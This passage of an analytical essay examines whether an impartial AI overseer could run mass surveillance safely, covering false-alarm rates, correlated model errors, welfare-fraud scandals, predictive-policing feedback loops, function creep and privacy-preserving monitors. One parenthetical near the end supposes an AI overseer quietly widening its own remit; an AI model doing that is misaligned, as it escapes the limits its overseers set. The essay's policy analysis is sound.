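These figures assume one judgment per person, whereas Bostrom's freedom tags would classify people's behaviour all day. If an overseer with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent judged everyone once a day, and its mistakes fell at random, it would flag about 31 per cent of innocent people at least once a year. In practice it would probably flag the same people repeatedly, because the things that made them look suspicious, such as unusual hobbies or friends, would seldom change from one day to the next.

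The harm from false alarms depends on what happens next. In Bostrom's design, a human officer looks at the feed first. If clearing an innocent person took ten minutes, a million alarms a day would occupy about 21,000 officers, far fewer than the Stasi employed to watch 17 million people. A government could easily afford that. But the officers would clear about 10,000 innocent people for every plotter, and might start clearing everyone out of habit. A frightened government might also skip this review, as in Xinjiang, where officials sent most of the people the software flagged in one week to camps.

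### Second opinions

A second check can greatly reduce the number of innocent people accused. If another checker were just as accurate, examined only the flagged people, and made mistakes unrelated to those of the original overseer, it would clear all but about 1,000 of the million innocent people and keep 98 of the 99 plotters flagged. A third check of the same kind would leave one innocent person and 97 plotters. Three of the original hundred plotters would then go free, which is a serious problem if any of them could destroy a city.

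This depends on the second checker's mistakes being unrelated to the overseer's. If the second checker wrongly confirmed half of the overseer's false alarms, 500,000 innocent people would remain under suspicion. Another copy of the same model looking at the same evidence would repeat nearly all the mistakes, leaving almost all of the million under suspicion.

Using a different company's model may not help much either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models often give the same wrong answer, and that this happens more often among more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by three companies' models, GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. The usual figure for human forecasters is between 0.1 and 0.3.

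*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests whether a vote among models would fix the problem. When models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on about 90 per cent. For 98 per cent of questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the others sometimes outvoted it. Some of this is because the 15 included weaker models, and none of these studies involved surveillance. Still, they are good reason to doubt that the AI systems on a panel would judge independently.

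Different evidence is more useful than another reading of the same evidence. If an overseer flags a man for buying a large amount of fertiliser, finding out whether he owns a farm is more useful than having another model examine the receipt. A human reviewer adds little if she sees only a summary written by the AI that flagged him.

### How accurate is message scanning?

The European Union already has something close to the imagined overseer. Some technology companies scan private messages for images of child sexual abuse, under a temporary exception to EU privacy law. The exception lapsed in April 2026, and in July lawmakers extended it to 2028, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). The best data on errors come from the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025), although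 each company counted errors differently.

Illegal content is a tiny share of what companies scan. In 2024 LinkedIn scanned more than 22 million images and two million videos from the EU and identified one illegal image. Microsoft scanned 9.6 billion items worldwide and identified about 26,000 as illegal, roughly one in 370,000.

Scanning works at these base rates because most of it looks only for images that people have already identified as abuse. Software turns each image into a digital fingerprint, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of those known images. Tests of the most widely used tool, PhotoDNA, suggest a false-positive rate of no more than one in 50 billion. Google's staff reviewed the 1,834 items its fingerprint software had flagged in the EU in 2024 and rejected ten.

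Finding new images, or adults who are grooming children, is harder because there is no list to check against. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, reported that in 2024 its moderators took no action on 13 per cent of the cases its software flagged as grooming, down from 20 per cent the year before.

The Commission's report also confuses two measures of accuracy. It says that a classifier made by Thorn, a child-protection organisation, can detect abuse images with 99 per cent precision, "meaning a 0.1% false positive rate". Precision is the share of flagged images that are really abusive, while the false-positive rate is the share of innocent images that are flagged. Precision falls as abusive images become rarer, and the two figures fit together only if roughly a tenth of the scanned images are abusive. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would have flagged about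 24,000 innocent files in LinkedIn's messages in 2024, alongside the one illegal image.

Police statistics are less flattering than the companies' own. Germany's federal police, the BKA (2025), received 205,728 tips in 2024 from the American clearing house that collects companies' reports, and judged 106,353, just over half, to be relevant under German law. Its head, Holger Münch, said that it eventually passed on about 16,000 cases to state authorities, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. The other half of the tips were not necessarily software errors, since a company may correctly report something under American law that Germany allows. But in each case a company sent somebody's private material to the police over something that was not a crime in Germany. *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026) reports that the BKA was still receiving more than 500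 tips a day in June 2026, about half of them still irrelevant.

EU negotiators are working on permanent rules. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), they have provisionally excluded encrypted messages, but by late November had not settled whether companies may scan for new images and grooming or whether a judge must approve the scanning. So the dispute is largely about the searches where the software makes the most mistakes.

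### Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits scandal

Governments have also used software to accuse people of welfare fraud. In the three best-known scandals, the main problem was a bad rule applied to a very large number of people.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly totals, so the software spread each total evenly across the year. A woman might have earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost her job and claimed benefits for six months. The software could calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had truthfully reported nothing, and bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

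The robodebt scheme wrongly accused hundreds of thousands of people of owing money, according to SBS. The Conversation reports that in November 2020, after a class action, the government agreed to repay A$751 million plus A$112 million in interest. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that a court approved a further A$475 million in June 2026, eleven years after the scheme began, and that the lawyers expected to start paying it out before the end of the year.

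Michigan's system, MiDAS, began deciding unemployment fraud cases automatically in October 2013. When a worker and an employer described a job differently, MiDAS sent the worker a questionnaire, often through an online account the worker no longer used, and it could treat silence as fraud. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state later admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions and that it had imposed large fines automatically. The state also seized wages and tax refunds.

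When the state reviewed findings that no human had checked, 93 per cent were wrong, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. A wider review of 62,784 cases from the system's first 22 months reversed 85 per cent of the accusations, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Unemployment Agency to issue $20.8M refunds for false jobless fraud* (2017). The refunds came to US$20.8 million. Victims waited until January 2024 for a court to approve a separate US$20 million settlement compensating them for the harm.

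In the Netherlands, the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. It ordered them to repay everything they had received, sometimes over small mistakes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The harsh demands began years before the tax office started using software to score applications for risk in 2013, so the algorithm blamed in NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024) doesn't fully explain the scandal. The software's designers had made foreign nationality a risk factor, and officials had decided that a family could lose its entire benefit over a small mistake.

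#### Did somebody's interest make it worse?

Defenders of the interest claim can fairly reply that although the software made the accusations in these cases, people with something to gain or protect kept the systems running.

The evidence for this is strongest in Australia. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved the first Robodebt settlement in 2021, he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, and said that "one should usually choose a stuff-up" over a conspiracy (The New Daily, *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement*, 2021). A royal commission later found that officials had received legal advice in 2014 that the plan would need new legislation, but left this out of the proposal they sent to ministers. The government had also budgeted for savings of more than A$1 billion. No court will now decide whether officials knowingly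 broke the law, because the lawyers dropped that claim in the second settlement (The New Daily, 2025).

Michigan, too, wanted its system to raise revenue, as well as improve efficiency and reduce fraud, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). The state then argued all the way to its supreme court that the victims had no right to compensation, and lost in 2022.

In the Netherlands, politicians demanded a tougher approach after news reports in 2013 about gangs stealing benefits, so officials had reason to look strict. They also had reason to hide their mistakes. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, advised that it had acted unlawfully towards one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament saw her memo only years later. Palmen later became the state secretary in charge of the compensation scheme and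 reported to parliament on it in that role (Palmen, 2026).

A disinterested overseer would have had no budget to meet or reputation to protect, so it might have admitted these errors years earlier and spared many people. But MiDAS accused about 50,000 people in under two years and seized money automatically, so even a government eager to correct itself would have found out too late for many of them. The governments and agencies whose interests prolonged the scandals would also still have been in charge.

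### When the records decide where police look

Other errors get worse over time because the watching determines what goes into the records. Predictive-policing software uses past crime data to direct patrols. Police then find more crime in the places they patrol, and these finds are fed back into the software as data that seem to confirm its predictions.

In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac used public health surveys to estimate where drug users lived in Oakland, California, then simulated police looking for drug crime with PredPol, a program used in Los Angeles and other cities. The program's predictions moved far from that estimate and kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, which were predominantly Black, according to the *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019). PredPol had no data on race. It assumed that each crime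 raised the chance of more crimes nearby, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks.

For example, suppose a city has two districts, North and South, and a patrol finds a crime on 10 per cent of its visits to either. Police used to visit North more often, so the records contain 60 crimes there and 40 in South. The software divides the patrol's visits in the same proportion. Over the next 1,000 days, the patrol goes to North 600 times and finds 60 crimes, and goes to South 400 times and finds 40. The records now show 120 crimes in North and 80 in South. North still seems 50 per cent more dangerous than South, and collecting more data this way will never show that the districts are equally dangerous.

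The result is worse if the districts differ slightly. If patrols find crime on 11 per cent of visits to North and 10 per cent of visits to South, a fair division would send about 52 per cent of patrols to North. Instead, North's share rises from 60 per cent to 61, then to 62, and keeps climbing. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) proves that a system like this eventually sends every patrol to the district with slightly more crime. The paper also simulates two real areas of Oakland, where the correct split was about 57 to 43, and the model again sent all the patrols to one of them. Adding crimes that residents had reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

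A fairly simple correction is for the software to ignore discovered crimes in proportion to patrol time. If police spend 90 per cent of their time in North and 10 per cent in South, it should ignore 90 per cent of the crimes they discover in North and 10 per cent of those they discover in South. This cancels the effect of the extra patrols, and in the simulations the patrols then settled close to the correct split. But Ensign and colleagues assumed that police and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere, which they admit is unrealistic.

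Real cities are also more complicated than the model. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) tested three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew over time in most scenarios, but it could fade and then return as crime moved between neighbourhoods.

Comprehensive monitoring might reduce this problem. An overseer that watched North and South equally would not mistake more patrols for more crime. But police would still have to choose which alarms to investigate thoroughly. If developers then retrained the overseer on the cases police had solved, it would learn most about the kinds of people police had chosen to investigate.

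### What better AI would fix

Many of these failures now look avoidable. Justice Murphy thought it should have been obvious to the Australian government that many welfare recipients do not earn a steady income, and a modern AI model asked to review the Robodebt formula would very likely have pointed this out. It could also have read payslips and bank statements for every case, which the department considered too expensive to have its staff do. An overseer that can examine context and request more evidence should make far fewer mistakes than software that compares two numbers.

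Proving that such an overseer was good enough would be difficult, though. To be 95 per cent confident that its false-positive rate was below one in ten million, testers would have to try it on about 30 million people they knew to be innocent and see no false alarms. The detection rate would be even harder to establish, because very few people have ever tried to destroy a city. Testers would have to use actors or simulations, and real plotters might behave differently.

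A false-positive rate also means little when people disagree about what counts as a violation. If a company's rules and German law define illegal images differently, the same report can be correct under the company's rules and wrong under German law. Programmers who automated a speed limit had the same kind of disagreement, and better AI would not settle it.

In other cases the overseer may lack the facts. When an employer says that a worker quit and the worker says she was fired, there may be no document that settles it. MiDAS handled this badly by treating people who didn't respond as guilty, but even a much more intelligent system would sometimes have to choose between two plausible stories. Recording everyone's conversations would provide more facts, but it would require the total surveillance whose safety is in question.

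People will also try to fool the overseer. A plotter who learns what sets off an alarm can avoid doing it, so a 99 per cent detection rate measured before launch may not last. Someone can also frame an enemy, as the lover did in 1935 when he planted a communist leaflet in a sofa. Today he could send an illegal image to the husband's phone. PhotoDNA would correctly identify the image, but the police might arrest the wrong man.

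### Who hears the appeal?

Any overseer will accuse some innocent people, and those people need a way to clear their names and recover what they have lost. How well this works depends on who considers their complaints and what happens to the accused in the meantime.

The simplest remedy is to complain to whoever made the accusation. In 2025 the BKA told Flokinet, a web-hosting company, to remove two videos as child pornography. Meister (2026), in *BKA meldet Kinderpornografie, die keine ist*, found that one showed the film composer Hans Zimmer at work and the other was a song by a Spanish opera singer. The BKA had automatically collected links from criminal websites and sent them out without checking each one. Flokinet replied within two hours, but the BKA withdrew the accusation on the fourth day, after a journalist had begun asking questions. Most accused people cannot count on a journalist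 taking up their case.

Companies that scan messages receive many more complaints. According to the European Commission, users appealed against Meta's decisions on about 76,900 items in 2024, and Meta restored about 1,800. Meta used the restored items to calculate its error rate of 0.12 per cent. This method counts an accusation as correct if an innocent user gave up or never complained. None of the companies reported a case that had reached a court.

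In Michigan, by contrast, the state upheld the fraud finding in only 8 per cent of appeals, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). But many of the accused missed the deadline to appeal because the agency had not properly notified them.

An independent court may also share the agency's mistake. Until October 2019, Dutch parents who appealed often lost because the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax office's all-or-nothing reading of the law. In Australia, some members of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals ruled from 2017 that averaged income could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal those rulings and kept using the method on everyone else. The New Daily mentions evidence, untested in court, that the government punished or dismissed tribunal members who ruled against it.

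An AI overseer would make it harder in some ways to appeal a false accusation. If another copy of the overseer heard the appeal, it would probably repeat the original error. A human judge would be more independent, but would need to see the evidence and understand why the system had raised the alarm. A government looking for terrorists would want to keep those reasons secret, because an explanation that helps an innocent person answer an accusation can also help a plotter avoid detection. The accused might then have to prove her innocence without knowing what she was supposed to have done.

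Compensation comes even later and can also go wrong. By January 2024, 68,376 people had come forward in the Dutch scandal and the government had recognised 33,335 as victims (DutchNews.nl, 2024). A year later, a committee warned that full compensation could take 15 to 20 years (NL Times, *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene*, 2025). The government hopes to finish the payments by the end of 2027. In early 2026, it also sent thousands of victims letters demanding repayment of other debts, which it had frozen in 2021 and which had grown with interest (DutchNews.nl, *Families in tax office scandal “shocked” by repayment demands*, 2026).

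NL Times (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that about 20,000 parents may have received compensation by mistake. Officials had assumed their own records were incomplete and decided to believe parents who said they never received an important letter. This was a reasonable choice after years of disbelieving innocent people. Like an overseer, a compensation scheme has to balance two kinds of error, since stricter checks would have prevented some mistaken payments but turned away more real victims.

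Some safeguards would limit the damage. The law could bar a government from seizing money or detaining anyone because of an alarm alone. It could also let appeal judges stop a faulty method for everyone, rather than correct it for one person at a time. Software would make such corrections easier. After the first Australian tribunal ruling against income averaging, a program could probably have found every debt calculated in the same way within days, but nobody ordered the department to look. A disinterested overseer might look without an order if its rules allowed it to cancel claims made by the government it works for, but a government relying on the money would have a reason to write those rules differently.

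## Would the monitoring stay within its first purpose?

A government that builds a monitoring system for one purpose often ends up using it for others. Critics call this mission creep, and scholars usually call it function creep. The Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops noticed that his colleagues used the scholarly term constantly without defining it or explaining what was wrong with the practice. *The concept of function creep* (2021), his paper, defines it as a change in the proper work of a data-processing system that transforms the system without people noticing and is therefore open to dispute. Each step looks like a small extension of what the system already does, so it doesn't prompt the debate that a new system would. In an essay, the AI Now Institute objects that this makes creep sound like an exception, when algorithmic systems normally take on new functions.

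If its purpose can change, a harmless monitoring system could become abusive even if the overseer stays the same. Whether a disinterested overseer would avoid abuse therefore depends partly on where the pressure for new uses comes from.

### Where the pressure comes from

After the IRA bombed London in the 1990s, the British government surrounded the city's financial district with cameras that read number plates and checked them against intelligence databases. *Control Creep* (Innes, 2001) reports that officials were soon using the system routinely to catch people who hadn't paid their car tax. Its developers were also selling the technology to councils that wanted to charge drivers for entering city centres.

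This happens largely because adding a use to an existing system costs far less than building the system. Once the threat of bombs had justified the cost of the cameras, using them to find unpaid tax required only a little extra software. Bostrom's freedom tags would cost about US$1.1 trillion a year for the whole world, and nobody would spend that to catch people who drop litter. But once everyone was wearing a tag, catching them would take little more than an update. The methods of analysis are also easy to reuse. Carrigan (2015), in *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep*, quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who points out that the tools companies use to judge credit risk also work for tracking terrorists.

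Innes describes other pressures to expand control. A shocking crime creates public demand for more of it, and politicians can gain by meeting that demand. If the new measures fail, the agency can argue that it needs more money and wider powers. He also suggests that governments may deliberately let a counter-terrorism tool spread to ordinary crime, because people object less to a tool with everyday uses. Anyone running Bostrom's system would be strongly tempted to do the same. An overseer looking for a hundred plotters among a billion people might go years without a visible success, and its managers would find it easier to defend the budget if it also caught burglars.

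| Pressure for new uses | Who it comes from | Would a disinterested overseer remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner wants results from an expensive system | The principal | No |
| One more use costs almost nothing | Anyone with a problem the system could solve | No |
| A crisis creates demand for more watching | The public, victims and politicians | No |
| The law describes the purpose vaguely | Legislators, and whoever interprets their wording | Partly, if the overseer reads the law narrowly and nobody overrules it |
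| Other agencies ask for access | Those agencies | Only if the rules let the overseer refuse |
| The agency doing the watching wants to grow | The overseer and its managers | Yes for the overseer, no for human managers |
| Suppliers want new customers | The companies that sell the system | No |

### School places, a murder and a pandemic

Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act of 2000 set rules for covert surveillance by a long list of public bodies. Its wording covered much more than terrorism, though newspapers later called it an anti-terrorism law. Local councils could have people followed to prevent or detect crime or to prevent disorder, and a council's own officials could approve the operation. In early 2008, Poole Borough Council secretly watched Jenny Paton and her family for about three weeks to find out whether they lived in a school's catchment area, which they did. Other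 councils used the act to investigate littering and dog fouling.

In August 2010 a tribunal ruled that Poole council had acted unlawfully. Parliament then narrowed the power. Since November 2012, councils have needed a magistrate's approval for covert surveillance and have generally been able to use it only for offences that carry at least six months in prison. So this kind of expansion can be reversed, but the public had to learn about it first, and the Patons found out only because the council told them.

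The council officials wanted to stop parents from cheating to get school places, which many other parents would have supported. They didn't need a grudge against the family to act as they did, and a disinterested overseer might have followed the same instructions.

In Singapore, the police could use data collected for contact tracing because of a law that the minister in charge had overlooked. The government launched an app called TraceTogether in March 2020 to trace the contacts of people with Covid-19. Phones running the app exchanged codes over Bluetooth when they were close together. If a user tested positive, the health ministry could collect the codes from her phone and work out whom she had met. In June 2020 the minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, promised that the data was only for contact tracing. In January 2021 another minister told parliament that the police could demand it under the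 criminal procedure code, and Balakrishnan admitted that he hadn't been thinking of that law when he made his promise. The police had already sought the data in a murder case.

By then almost four in five residents were using the app or a matching token. Parliament responded within a month by limiting police use of the data to seven categories of serious crime, such as murder and terrorism. When the government shut the system down in 2023, it said it had deleted everything except the data from the murder case. This was fairly mild creep, and most people would want the police to solve a murder. But residents had accepted the system on a promise that the law didn't support.

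Germany's Corona-Warn-App stayed within its purpose because the authorities had no central list of who had met whom that the police could demand. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, a server published her phone's random codes, and each of the other phones checked on the device whether it had been near hers. A separate German app, Luca, did record who visited bars and restaurants. In late 2021, police in Mainz investigating a man's death after a visit to a restaurant got names from Luca through the local health office and contacted 21 possible witnesses. The law already prohibited this use, and prosecutors apologised after journalists reported it.

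### When should a chatbot company call the police?

AI companies are now under pressure to use systems meant for enforcing their own rules to report users to the police. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a ChatGPT user's account but did not alert the authorities. In February 2026 that user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Canadian ministers met the company and were disappointed with what it offered. The justice minister threatened new legislation unless it quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*.

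OpenAI then wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, saying that if it discovered the same account today, it would report it under its new criteria. According to Reuters' *OpenAI outlines steps to boost safety measures* (2026), it also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of people who repeatedly broke its rules on violence. Solomon said the company would review old cases and report any that met the new standard, but OpenAI did not confirm this, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*.

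OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company monitors conversations for threats. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. Staff investigate a small number more thoroughly, and the company tells the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, even if the user hasn't mentioned a target, a weapon or a time. OpenAI made more than 200 such reports between July and September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), but published no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many of those people were dangerous. The company also plans to give less information about weapons to users it thinks are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent.

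Canada's proposed law, Bill C-34, goes less far than the ministers' threats suggested. The text published by the Parliament of Canada doesn't require chatbot companies to report users to the police. Companies would have to tell a regulator how many such reports they make and what criteria they use, if any. If a user expressed an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone, the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service with human staff. But another clause would let the government add further measures for these situations by regulation, and its wording might be broad enough to cover police reports. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, an opinion article in the Epoch Times, argues that even the disclosure rule will encourage companies to hand over private chats, which the police would otherwise need a judge's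 permission to see. The bill was still before Parliament in October, when the government tabled the constitutional assessment in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026).

British Columbia has sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). Other lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). If the allegation is true, a watcher reported too little out of self-interest. The demand for more reporting came from victims and elected officials, who had good reasons for it.

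The result could still be a system that reports far too many people. Let *F* be what it costs a company to report a harmless user, *M* what it costs to miss a killer, and *p* the probability that a particular user will attack. Reporting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, and staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. The company does better by reporting whenever

*p > F / (F + M)*

If the company considers missing a killer 99 times as bad as making a false report, it should report anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attacking. Lawsuits could raise that ratio, because families of murder victims can sue over a missing report, while someone who gets an unexpected visit from the police may never learn what caused it. At a ratio of 999, the threshold falls to 0.1 per cent, and 999 of every 1,000 people just above it are harmless. An AI overseer that wanted nothing for itself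 would set the same threshold if somebody gave it the same ratio.

American law gives companies more freedom than Canadian ministers wanted to allow OpenAI. In *Balancing Safety and Privacy*, de Mello Barreto (2025) explains that AI companies may disclose a chat to the authorities if they reasonably believe someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, but have no clear duty to do so. He warns that requiring companies to report whatever they find might lead some to stop looking.

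Governments also ask for chats. OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 224 requests for account details, 75 for the content of conversations and 10 emergency requests in the second half of 2025. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 620, 146 and 28 for the first half of 2026. Some of the increase may reflect user growth, but it fits the usual pattern of agencies asking for data once they know somebody has it.

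### The purchased-data loophole

Many records that interest the police begin as commercial data. A weather app may sell its users' locations to a data broker, who can sell them to a government agency. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that the police generally need a warrant to get somebody's location history from a phone company. Several agencies have concluded that they do not need one to buy similar data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told a senator in 2021 that its staff had searched purchased data for Americans' locations five times in two and a half years. In 2024, the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this loophole, but the Senate did not.

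The intelligence agency required special permission for each of those searches. Without such a rule, an agency may be limited mainly by its analysts' time, and language models would largely remove that limit. Amodei worried about this in the dispute with the Pentagon. *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Patel, 2026) likewise warns that access to commercial models gives the Pentagon a powerful surveillance tool that it could use on Americans.

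AI companies and federal law enforcement may also soon exchange more information about American citizens. Boguslaw (2026), in *AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters*, reports that industry groups have spent months lobbying the US government to designate AI as critical infrastructure, like dams and hospitals, which would expand this exchange. Unnamed sources told Boguslaw that the main effect would be more surveillance of the industry's critics. Supporters argue that AI qualifies because nearly every other critical sector now depends on it. The unnamed sources are weak evidence of what the lobbyists intend, but whatever the intent, an agreement to share information about sabotage could later be extended to protest.

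### A monitor that can give only one kind of answer

In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, proposed a technical solution called *output-limited monitoring*, in which the monitor examines a great deal but can release only a narrow, fixed kind of answer. A police officer who opens a bag to look for a bomb also sees everything else in it, whereas a perfect bomb-sniffing dog would reveal only whether there was a bomb. The bag's owner could also hear for herself whether the dog barked.

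Software can do something similar with records. To find out whose phone was near three bank robberies, police have traditionally collected tens of thousands of people's records from the phone towers and looked for a name that appeared each time. Garfinkel describes a method from 2014 that gives them only the names on all three lists. Another method, designed to detect tax fraud in Estonia, finds sales that do not match the buyer's records without showing officials either company's accounts.

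These methods rely on *secure multiparty computation*, which lets several computers calculate a result together without any of them having access to the original data. Suppose two companies want to know their combined number of suspicious orders, but neither will reveal its own. The first has 7 and splits it into three random-looking numbers that add up to 7, such as 52, −31 and −14. The second has 5 and splits it into −20, 44 and −19. Each of three servers receives one number from each company and adds them, getting 32, 13 and −33. Those totals add up to 12, the combined number of suspicious orders, but no server received the 7 or the 5. More elaborate versions can also compare records.

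A regulator could use this to check whether companies that make DNA to order had sold anyone the genes of a dangerous virus:

1. The regulator and the companies agree on a list of dangerous sequences and a program that looks for them. They publish a digital fingerprint of both, so that anyone would notice a change.
2. Each company splits its order records into random-looking pieces and sends them to servers run by different organisations.
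3. The servers compare the orders with the list without putting the records back together.
4. They release one answer for each company, "violation" or "no violation", along with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which shows that the agreed program produced the answer but reveals nothing else.
5. The servers delete the pieces. If the answer is "violation", the regulator asks a court for permission to inspect that company.

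With this design, an official could not look up a former girlfriend's orders, and a later government could not search old records for something new. The zero-knowledge proof also weakens a common excuse for secrecy, that publishing the details of a procedure would help people evade it. Garfinkel cites work by Joshua Kroll showing that an agency can prove it is following an approved procedure without publishing those details. However, the monitor can check only what it receives, so it would find nothing wrong if a company left an order out of its records.

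The bigger weakness is that somebody has to decide what counts as a violation. Short answers offer little protection if a principal can keep asking new questions. Each yes-or-no answer can halve the number of people under suspicion, so 33 well-chosen questions can identify one person among eight billion. Even a single question can do great harm if the monitor answers it about each person separately. Officials in Xinjiang needed only a list of names to fill the camps, not a file on everyone's private life. A government could get such a list by redefining "violation" as attending a banned prayer meeting, even if the monitor revealed nothing else. The proof attached to each answer would confirm that the monitor had applied the new definition correctly.

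Apple ran into this objection in 2021, when it announced a plan to check photos on customers' phones against fingerprints of known child abuse images. The company would have learned nothing about an account until the account had about 30 matches. Critics warned that a government could order Apple to add fingerprints of other images, such as political posters. Apple said it would refuse and would use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. It dropped the plan in December 2022 and later gave the risk of wider surveillance as one of its reasons.

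*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask, Garfinkel and others, develops these ideas further. It treats control over changes to the rules, which it calls flow governance, as a separate problem from hiding the data and checking the answers. Cryptography can help, for example by requiring several people to approve each change, but it can't ensure that they will refuse a bad one.

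In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, Herd suggests that a worldwide version might be possible. If the world needed a panopticon to stop people from building new weapons, several parties might run it together, using AI systems that the public could verify. Those systems would answer security questions but keep private any information that somebody could abuse. Herd offers this as a hope and does not work out a design. A list of virus genes is much easier to fix in advance than a question such as "Is anyone building a new kind of weapon?", because an AI has to use judgment to answer the second. Whoever retrained the AI could change what it counted as a weapon without changing a word of the question. (An overseer might also widen its own remit in this way.)

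The technology is also at an early stage. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a 2024 demonstration in which OpenMined, a privacy organisation, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test a model privately. They used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in place of a modern one, and five rows of a biology dataset in place of a confidential test. The secure computation took just over a minute. Checking a whole population's conversations would be a far larger task.

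### Expiry dates and split control

Legal limits can keep the definition of a violation from widening when the technology can't. For AI chats, de Mello Barreto suggests that automated systems should scan only for listed signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build a biological weapon. Companies would not send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and would delete data after a fixed period unless a warrant preserved it. The police could not use the data for other crimes, even ones they came across by accident. An independent board would check whether the monitoring was expanding beyond its purpose, and people could sue over improper access. The ban on other uses is the most important of these limits, because it would close the gap that Singapore's minister overlooked. Officials sometimes break such a ban, as they did in Mainz, but the ban there gave the public a clear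 reason to call their actions wrong.

Limits can weaken even if nobody changes them. American banks have had to report cash transactions of more than $10,000 since the early 1970s, and the threshold stayed the same for at least half a century. Ten thousand dollars then would be worth more than $70,000 today, so inflation has extended the rule to transactions worth much less. As ordinary computers improve, a rule for powerful AI chips could similarly come to cover consumer devices.

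A *sunset clause*, which ends a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, forces them to reconsider the power. Its record is mixed. Congress set parts of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire, then repeatedly renewed them. One part, Section 215, became the legal basis for collecting records of most Americans' phone calls, which Edward Snowden revealed to the public in 2013. When Section 215 next came up for renewal, in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection, and it let the section lapse in 2020. A sunset clause is therefore most useful when voters know what the power has done. It also helps if the equipment is dismantled and the data deleted when the law expires, since a government can quickly restart a system it has only switched off.

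Splitting control among several parties makes it harder to redefine what counts as a violation. Suppose five independent organisations must all approve any change, and each has a 10 per cent chance of approving a bad one. The chance that all five approve it is 1 in 100,000. But if each has a 90 per cent chance of approving an urgently needed change, all five will approve it only 59 per cent of the time. Requiring only three approvals would let through more of the needed changes, but also more of the bad ones.

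These figures also assume that the five decide separately. If one government appoints them all, the chance of approving a bad change may be close to 10 per cent. A terrorist attack could have much the same effect even on five independent organisations, because all of them would face the same frightened public at once.

### When opting out looks suspicious

Surveillance can also spread through people's own choices. Singapore's contact-tracing program, TraceTogether, was voluntary at first, but from May 2021 the government required residents to use its app or token to enter many public places. AI Frontiers' *Opt-In Surveillance Is Approaching* (2026) describes how voluntary surveillance could become compulsory without any government involvement.

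The essay's example is an AI assistant that has enough information about its user to give her a reference for an employer, a landlord or a possible partner. People with good records would share these references first, because they would benefit most. People who didn't share theirs would then look worse, and those among them with the best records would start sharing too. Economists call this process *unraveling*.

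For example, suppose ten job applicants have reliability scores from 1 to 10, and an employer assumes that anyone who hides their score has the average of all the hidden scores. At first that average is 5.5, so the applicants with scores of 6 to 10 reveal them. The hidden scores now average 3, so the applicants with 4 and 5 reveal theirs too. The average falls to 2, then to 1.5, until only the applicant with a score of 1 is still hiding it. Nine of the ten have shared their scores, even though the employer never required it and every reference was honest.

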